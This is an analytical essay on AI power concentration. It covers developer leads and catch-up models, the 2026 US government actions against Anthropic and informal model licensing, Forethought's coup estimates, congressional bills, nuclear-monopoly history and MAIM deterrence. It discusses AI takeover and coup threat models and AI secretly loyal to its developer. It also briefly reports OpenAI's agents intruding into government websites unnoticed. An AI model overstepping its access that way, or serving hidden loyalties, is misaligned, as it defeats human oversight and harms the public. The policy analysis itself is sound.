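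Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts it as a catastrophe if nearly all humans permanently lose power, whether one AI or many are responsible. Many unfriendly AIs could compete fiercely with each other and still leave people with no power. People's power would depend on how many of the surviving AIs cared about them, and on how much the others needed to bargain with those that did.

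### How three months could become two and a half years

Cotra also explains how a small lead could become decisive even if every AI is obedient. The leading companies are now a few months apart at most, so their products are fairly interchangeable. If AI takes over the research and greatly speeds it up, a lead of a few months will amount to far more progress.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a rival when its research suddenly becomes ten times faster. Three months later, the rival reaches the same point and speeds up too. The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but the leader's AI is now 30 months ahead at the old pace of research.

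*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that in 2025 better algorithms were making training about three times as efficient each year, and that improvements after training added roughly another factor of three. Together they made the same computing power about nine times as effective every year. At that rate, a three-month lead in software is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much computing power, and a lead of two and a half years to having about 240 times as much.

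The leader still has only three months before its rival reaches its current level, so it would have to use its advantage quickly. Three months may be enough. The same paper imagines the twentieth century running ten times faster, and in that version the Manhattan Project starts three months before the bomb falls on Hiroshima. But people and institutions wouldn't speed up tenfold along with the technology. A company whose AI designed a new weapon in a week might still need months to build it, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects much slower gains wherever research depends on slow or expensive experiments.

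Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a lead of a few months would give a company AI vastly more powerful than any rival's. If Claude were that AI, police and armies might have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" to protect people from Claude. Keeping several companies level could prevent this, but a closer race leaves each of them less time for safety. Cotra prefers rules that would make companies sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law.

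*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that the leader might also hit an obstacle that greatly slows its progress while the others catch up, and that even a large gap is useless if it closes before the leader can exploit it. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) considers several competing AIs more likely than one winner, partly because extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns and hardware can't expand as fast as software improves.

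Followers can also learn from the leader, through published research, departing employees or theft. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present level:

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the pace of the follower's own research, and δ is the rate at which the leader's advances spread to the follower. A follower whose research is slower than the leader's can take much longer to catch up than the calendar lead suggests. In the paper's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. In the fuller model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, while halving the spread of the leader's advances adds 2.9. A leader trying to stay ahead may therefore gain more from guarding its secrets than from holding back its rivals' research.

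### Gaps between developers in late 2026

Public rankings suggest that the leading AI developers are now only weeks apart. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its main index with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A day later Google took the lead with 59 points (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google behind both (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

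A developer can also fall well behind and recover. Google went more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its cheaper Flash range. Then in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a single release scored 12 points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash and matched OpenAI's best.

It isn't clear which developer is ahead. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on work such as chip design, biology and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. In the lag-attack-defence model, this doubt discourages attack, because a developer that wrongly believes it is leading may itself be caught undefended.

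The lag of open-weight models shows how soon a capability spreads beyond the companies that control the best systems. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can handle.

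The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune their models to public tests. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private material in October, the gap between the best open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12.

If the leading companies were still three weeks apart when an intelligence explosion began, the followers would survive in the simple model as long as defence took at least three weeks less than attack. For an open-weight developer three months behind, defence would have to take at least three months less. If AI progress became ten times faster, a three-week lead would equal about seven months of progress at the earlier pace. But these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company that planned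 to use its best AI against its rivals would have a strong reason to keep it out of them.

### How far AI could speed up research

The value of a lead depends on how much AI speeds up research, and the case for a large speed-up is based on growth rates. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. AI adds little to the total at first, but once its contribution is comparable to the human one, the total would grow far faster than it does now. The paper's forecast is that this growth will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

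However, research doesn't speed up in proportion to the labour available. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run only about 1.33 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to remove 90% of research time, including time spent waiting for experiments to run. A developer could therefore have AI write nearly all of its code and make discoveries only modestly faster.

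A developer that shut out all its competitors would not necessarily be in control. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein advise against applying their model to conflicts between AIs and humans, because humanity has no takeoff or lag to measure and such a conflict would look more like a conventional war. A government can stop a company without having a rival model, as long as it can still send police to the data centre.

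## The US government and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government acted twice against Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and Google for the lead in AI. The first dispute was about military contracts, and Anthropic fought the government in court. The second was about the release of new models, which Anthropic withdrew when the government ordered it to. Both disputes bear on whether a leading developer could escape its own government's control, although Anthropic never tried to.

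### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

Anthropic let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its AI system Claude, but its contracts ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

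According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. On 3 March Hegseth formally labelled Claude a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose product might compromise its systems.

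The Pentagon had another supplier ready. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, points out that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic. Even so, the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran when the Pentagon declared it a risk.

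Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it had to sue in two courts because the government had used two different laws. A federal judge in California blocked one designation on 26 March while the case went on. In April the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

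Litigation narrowed the government's claims to something far short of a ban on any business with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the designation wouldn't even stop them from using it to write software for a military system.

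### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave only a few partners access to it. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for the government to review such models. The order expressly states that it does not create any licensing requirement.

Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, but everybody lost access, presumably because it is hard to identify the foreign users of a public service. The models became available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare.

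The government's involvement extended to OpenAI on 26 June. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". On 8 July, news came that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

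Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing. The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence against the view, suggested by the earlier dispute, that the export controls were further punishment for Anthropic's stand on military use. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took that treatment to show that the government was not singling Anthropic out. However, OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic lost a product that customers were already using.

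Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days, and OpenAI's general release was delayed by at least 12. These delays are short, but the leading developers are only weeks apart, so a government that can hold back one company's release for three weeks can decide whose model is the best on sale.

### The two rulings and the White House pledge

The California court ruled first, in Anthropic's favor. It found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court called the record that the government had submitted to justify its actions "slim."

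On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. It accepted the argument that the danger lay in Anthropic's ability to influence how its models behave. The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. Anthropic could win in California and still be shut out of the Pentagon's systems.

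The majority's reasoning matters beyond this case because a state has good reason not to depend on a supplier that can change what the army's AI does. That ability is what makes the executives in the Apex story powerful. But Anthropic used its influence to forbid mass surveillance and autonomous killing. If every supplier gives up that influence, there will be one fewer group able to refuse an order from the head of state.

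Four days after the ruling, about 20 AI executives and investors had lunch at the White House and, along with Trump, signed a "morally binding" commitment. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that it encourages companies to put internal controls on training, appoint a team that prevents unintended intrusions by their AI, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which according to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg means the company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. Trump also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without saying who would sit on it or what it could do.

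The companies had given the government reasons to ask for more. That same month, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator in the middle of the year. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. Apparently the Commerce Department hadn't known about them either, though it was ordering AI models off the market in June, around the same time.

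On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear Anthropic's case because of that record.

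The conflict doesn't seem to have done Anthropic much financial harm. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. By the end of the first day's trading, its founders and employees, about 5,300 people, held shares worth $433 billion. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) relays a comparison with the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households, which is $432 billion. A supply-chain label would not prevent a developer from gradually gaining power over its government through wealth.

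### Licensing without a law

Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the US now effectively has a licensing system for advanced AI. He points to the events of June and July. The government published an order that called its framework voluntary, then showed with the export controls what it could do to a company that released a model without its approval. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to hold back its own model and waited for clearance. A developer that has watched all of these steps will ask the government before it launches a model, even though none of them creates a licence.

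People with quite different politics agree that the administration is controlling AI informally. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, called the June order a disguised and involuntary licensing regime, an argument its author had also made when Trump signed it. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, cited two unnamed sources who said the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. In the same story, a White House official denied giving approvals for AI releases.

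Unlike an ordinary licensing system, this one has no published standards and no way for a company to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether a developer may still share a model with a foreign government. The Center for American Progress says the president could give only one party's national committee early access before an election, or hold up a company while letting a rival his family had invested in go ahead. Nobody has shown that either has happened. Both companies that have faced government intervention so far got their models onto the market within a month of it.

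The legal basis is weak. Just Security argues that the president can't lawfully require permits for AI models without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But OpenAI agreed to a request, which leaves little for a court to strike down, and a company with another model to launch in a few months has reason not to sue.

### What the state could stop and what it couldn't see

One lesson people draw from 2026 is that a state can stop a company. The Commerce Department removed what may have been the most capable models on the market with one order, and it didn't need any AI of its own to do it. Anthropic could only comply and argue against the order.

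This shows less than it seems to, because a developer that wanted to escape its state would need its best model for its own research more than it would need customers. Taking a model off the market doesn't take it away from the company that made it. The government also had substitutes for Claude, so competition between developers strengthened the state. The Pentagon could hardly have dropped its only capable supplier. Its 180-day timetable already shows some dependence. If the army and police came to rely entirely on one company, as Cotra fears, an order to stop using its AI would disarm them.

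The government has also fallen behind AI companies in its knowledge of the technology. Segal puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The people who understand the models best work for the companies. In April the government learned what Mythos could do because Anthropic announced it, which a company with worse intentions would not have done.

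The other lesson is that the state becomes the single controller. Linch, a reader, replied to Cotra's essay that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the government. The president's officials would then decide which models developers released and what goals they trained into them. Some people want this. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own.

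The US government was not a single controller in 2026, because other actors could and did overrule it. A court threw out one of its two designations, and Chinese developers didn't need its permission. The government didn't try to direct the companies' research, and the September pledge left the companies to inspect themselves. It controlled whether models reached the public but knew little about what developers did before release. This complicates both lessons, because a president could reward and punish developers, but a developer could do a great deal before the president found out.

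### A 23% chance of rule by fewer than 25 people

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. A ruling committee like the one in *AI 2027*, with its ten to twenty members, would fall under that threshold.

The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers make it obedient, so the overall chance is lower for anyone who doubts either condition. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both would get about 12% from the worlds where both hold, plus whatever chance they assign to the other worlds, where the AI itself might take control.

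Heads of government play a part in more than half of the 23%. The routes that contribute the most are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders account for only about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total, mainly because a company's own government can notice its growing power and stop it.

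nonplus arrived at these numbers by mixing gut estimates with a simple model, but the inputs to the model are also gut estimates, just more detailed ones. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a step that someone forgot. It doesn't add evidence, and the stated ranges are wide. It would be a mistake to make much of the difference between 23% and, say, 15%. The ranking of the routes is more useful, because it rests on an argument that people can check against events.

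The events of 2026 support half of that argument. The government clearly has the means to stop a company, at least for now. But its ability to notice when one is becoming too powerful looks much weaker, since it learned about intruders in its own systems from an outside lab. The events also make the alliance between a leader and a company easier to imagine. A president can delay a rival's release or cut it off from government work, and in return the company can supply AI with no conditions on its use. Nothing suggests that Trump and any developer have made such a bargain, but the means for one now exist, and they don't depend on who is president.

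### Cotra's two rules

Cotra doubts that anyone could engineer a precise tie between several companies, and proposes two rules instead to keep the leader accountable.

One possible rule would require a company to sell any model that it uses internally. This would prevent the company from privately using superintelligent AI to design weapons while everyone else had only last year's AI. But some models may be too dangerous to sell to anyone who asks, which is why Anthropic limited Mythos to a few partners. In June the government forbade what this rule would require. A company could obey both the rule and a government ban on sales if it had to stop using any model it wasn't allowed to sell. But a safety order would then shut down its research as well, and companies would fight every such order for as long as they could. The rule would also need to cover price and timing. Otherwise, a company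 could technically comply and keep most of its advantage by charging a very high price or using a model for three months before listing it.

The other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train in a different loyalty. This directly addresses the worry that an army's AI might be secretly loyal to its maker. It does less to constrain the head of state. Anthropic refused uses that the Pentagon considered lawful, and a model trained only to obey the law might have accepted them. The law can also be unclear when it matters. By September 2026, two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about the government's treatment of Anthropic, and a law-abiding AI would have had to decide what to do until the conflict was resolved.

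Cotra says both rules would need a third party to verify compliance. The September pledge provides for auditors, but they report to the company's board.

### Forethought's measures against AI-enabled coups

In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn about AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI that is secretly loyal to its developer, and the possibility that a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman help with weapons, strategy and hacking. In an introduction to the report, Davidson says such a coup would follow the same steps as an AI takeover, except that the AI would seize power for a small group instead of for itself. Anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

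The report proposes measures for developers and governments. Most of them face a difficulty that the events of 2026 make clearer.

| Measure | Who would act | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Set and enforce rules against misusing AI | Developers | Executives would be policing themselves |
| Audit AI for secret loyalties | Developers | Auditors who answer to the board can't do much about a disloyal board |
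| Share the best AI with several parties | Developers | The White House may decide who gets it |
| Adopt principles for the government's own use of AI | Governments | A government can rewrite its principles or keep them secret |
| Oversee leading developers more closely | Governments | Closer oversight gives a head of state more leverage over them |
| Buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers | Governments | Suppliers that all accept the same terms offer little protection |

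The last measure is probably the most practical, because governments already buy most things from more than one supplier. It protects against a company's secret loyalty, since one supplier's AI could check another's. It protects against a president only if at least one supplier is willing to refuse a demand, and the Pentagon expelled the supplier that did. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that, if the ruling stands, companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

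Hadshar told Qureshi that several branches of government should have the best AI. A legislature with its own capable models could check the executive's claims about a developer, or notice that the army's AI obeys one man. Giving the branches this access would cost little. But a law or contract that the White House can't cancel would have to provide it, because the administration has started to choose who gets early access.

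### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would turn the informal licensing of 2026 into formal licensing. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models cause third parties harm that nobody intended, and let the government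 limit how fast capabilities grow.

The evaluators are the most important part of the draft for the question of who controls AI, because an official working on site might notice a model that the company is keeping for itself. A release rule applies only when a company wants to sell a model. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in a field where the lead changed hands twice this autumn.

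All three bills would place the regulator in the department that issued the June order, under officials the president can dismiss. A law would still improve on the present arrangement, because a company could hold the regulator to the law's terms. The Center for American Progress would go further by requiring the government to disclose any restriction on a model, having courts review the restriction, and possibly letting Congress overturn it. The center accepts that presidents need some way to restrict a dangerous model temporarily.

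Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That requirement would have made the June order much harder to issue, and it would protect companies from a vindictive president. It would also protect a dangerous company until the government could prove the danger, using evidence held mostly by the company. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

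These rules would not bind developers in other countries. Yet an autocracy overtaking the democracies is one of the two largest routes in the Forethought estimate, and RANE warns that limits on American releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A government that restrains its own companies will therefore want some assurance about foreign developers.

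## The American nuclear monopoly and deterrence of an AI monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No rival could defend against them, but the United States still didn't come to rule the world. The balance of power that followed avoided a third world war, but at times only narrowly. People now cite both periods as precedents when they argue about whether states should let one of them monopolise advanced AI.

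### Four years with the only bombs

The American arsenal was much smaller than most people thought at the time. The historian David Alan Rosenberg counted two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. They were stored in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. About 30 bombers, all from one base in New Mexico, could carry them.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of the air force's planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity. But they didn't expect the Soviet government to surrender, and they thought its army could still advance quickly into Western Europe.

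Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. President Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war.

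Truman's government instead offered to give up the bomb on certain conditions. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspection discussed later. It had little reason to accept Baruch's sequence, which would have stopped its own programme while the Americans still had their weapons. The talks failed, and Soviet scientists went on building a bomb with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

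The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has made a prominent proposal for AI that resembles Baruch's. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his view that the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win the race. China would accept limits on the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. The Soviet Union refused similar terms when the United States was four years ahead. China might accept them if it were sure of losing, but it would also have to trust the United States to keep its promise afterwards.

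The monopoly wasn't enough to win even smaller disputes. Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain to hint at an atomic attack, though these planes couldn't carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for almost a year, until an airlift defeated it.

The United States had too few bombs to disarm the Soviet Union, and after sending most of its soldiers home it had no means of occupying the country. The Soviet army could have retaliated against Western Europe. Few American voters wanted another war. Officials also expected the Soviet Union to take longer to test a bomb than it did. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for that test.

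In the lag-attack-defence model, the Soviet lag was 49 months, and the United States still couldn't have prepared a decisive attack in that time. AI could be different because AI that does AI research would help design its successor, which an atomic bomb can't do. If AI also found a way to disarm a rival without killing millions of people, some of Truman's reasons for restraint would no longer apply.

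### The balance after 1949

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other, although Soviet pilots secretly flew against Americans in Korea and proxy wars killed millions. Most scholars think nuclear weapons were at least part of the reason. The nuclear balance protected governments regardless of how they treated their own people. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States stayed out, partly because it feared nuclear war.

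It also came close to failing by accident. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty near Moscow, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure. Investigators found that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

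Petrov's superiors might also have waited for confirmation from radar, so we can't be sure that he alone prevented a war. But the long peace doesn't show that the risk was small. If an accidental nuclear war had a 1% chance each year, the chance of getting from 1949 to 2026 without one would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. We therefore can't tell from several decades of survival whether the yearly risk was 1% or 0.1%.

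AI has already caused a false alarm. In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They called off the operation when officials found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. As in Petrov's case, somebody had time to check the alarm before acting on it. The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), though that headline is a bit strong because boarding a ship needn't start a war.

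### Why a fast shift in power can cause war

Even without an accident, rational rivals may go to war because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain how a rapid change in relative strength can cause this problem.

Suppose an established power and a rising one divide something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight in the first year, the winner takes everything in both years, and each side loses 20 from the fighting. The established power has a 70% chance of winning now, so attacking is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to it. In the second year, the rising power will give the established power only as much as the established power could expect from fighting then. To keep the peace, its first-year share has to make up the rest of the 120.

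| Established power's chance of winning in year two | What it gets in year two | What it needs in year one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (no shift) | 50 | 70 | Peace |
| 50% (moderate shift) | 30 | 90 | Peace |
| 20% (large shift) | 0 | 120 | War |

In the last case, the rising power can hand over at most 100 in the first year. It would be willing to promise another 20 in the second, since it would keep 80, compared with an average of 40 if there were a war. But once it is stronger, nothing forces it to keep that promise. The established power knows this and attacks, even though neither side is greedy, mistaken or badly informed.

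A more destructive war changes the result. If each side lost 60 in a war, attacking would be worth only 80, so the established power would take the 100 and keep the peace. This is one way to understand nuclear deterrence. It may also help explain American restraint before 1949, when Washington knew that its monopoly would end but would have suffered heavy losses, above all in Europe, in a war to prolong it. AI could make war more likely by shifting power faster than any earlier technology and by giving states a way to attack with little loss to themselves, such as a cyberattack on a rival's data centre.

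RAND, an American policy research institute, has seen signs of this reasoning in exercises where participants advised the US government after the arrival of human-level AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought such AI would favour whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

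### One dominant power or several

If shifts in power cause wars, a world with one power that no other can challenge might be the most peaceful. Scholars of international relations have argued about this since the Cold War, partly over which wars to count.

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that two great powers are safer than many. Each watches the other and relies mainly on its own strength, so neither has to guess what many shifting allies will do. Waltz later called a single dominant power the least durable arrangement, because such a power tends to overreach and other states eventually combine against it. His view is therefore a problem for both sides of the AI dispute, since he would have expected trouble in a world of many AI powers but wouldn't have expected a monopoly to last.

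William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead after the Soviet collapse was so large that no state could hope to win a contest for first place. He said this removed the rivalry behind the worst wars in history, and that other major states did better by cooperating with the United States than by opposing it.

Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), agreed that the great powers weren't fighting each other, but noted that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. A dominant power has no equal to restrain it. Weaker states that defy it have no strong ally to protect them, so they have a reason to arm themselves, which can provoke the attack they fear.

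Wohlforth's argument matters more to someone who wants to minimise deaths, since a war between great powers could kill far more people than the wars Monteiro counted. But the United States was never a single controller, because Russia and China kept nuclear weapons that it couldn't safely attack. A country or company with a true AI monopoly would face no such limit. Its wars might be short, one-sided and rare, but the people on the losing side would have nobody to ask for help.

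### Threatening to sabotage an AI monopoly

Established powers could avoid the choice in the bargaining example if they could stop the shift in power without a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose doing this through deterrence. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own, and they want that threat to discourage anyone from trying.

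Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project beforehand instead of threatening revenge after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence, so it can work even if the sabotaged state never learns who was responsible. States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and only as a last resort bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, hope that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could verify each other's compliance in a more stable way.

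MAIM can work only if rivals can see a dangerous project, reach it and tell when to act.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can see a rival's progress towards superintelligence, because spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. Senior American policymakers professed surprise when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025. A state could miss such a breakthrough, or it could see a rival buying chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. The spying that MAIM requires could also turn into theft, since an agent who can check a rival's progress can often copy it.

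Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but blame it on the race itself. States that feared a rival's AI would spy and consider sabotage with or without MAIM, and MAIM would at least add inspections and regular talks. The difficulty is getting the inspections. States are supposed to win them by threatening sabotage, but as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects, they can't tell when to carry out the threat unless they already have them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours deterrence that would prevent advanced AI development altogether.)

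Reaching an AI project looks easier. Large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable factories. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. But Iran was already at war, and these sites were within easy range. Attacking a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be much riskier.

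Sabotage might also do too little. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme but probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going. Such delays would not be enough to prevent superintelligence, but slowing the leader may be enough to keep one side from pulling ahead if the others can catch up in the meantime.

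Better security would protect a company's models from criminals and terrorists, but it would also weaken MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security has to be strong enough to keep models away from such groups but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage the work. That balance may be hard to maintain for long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

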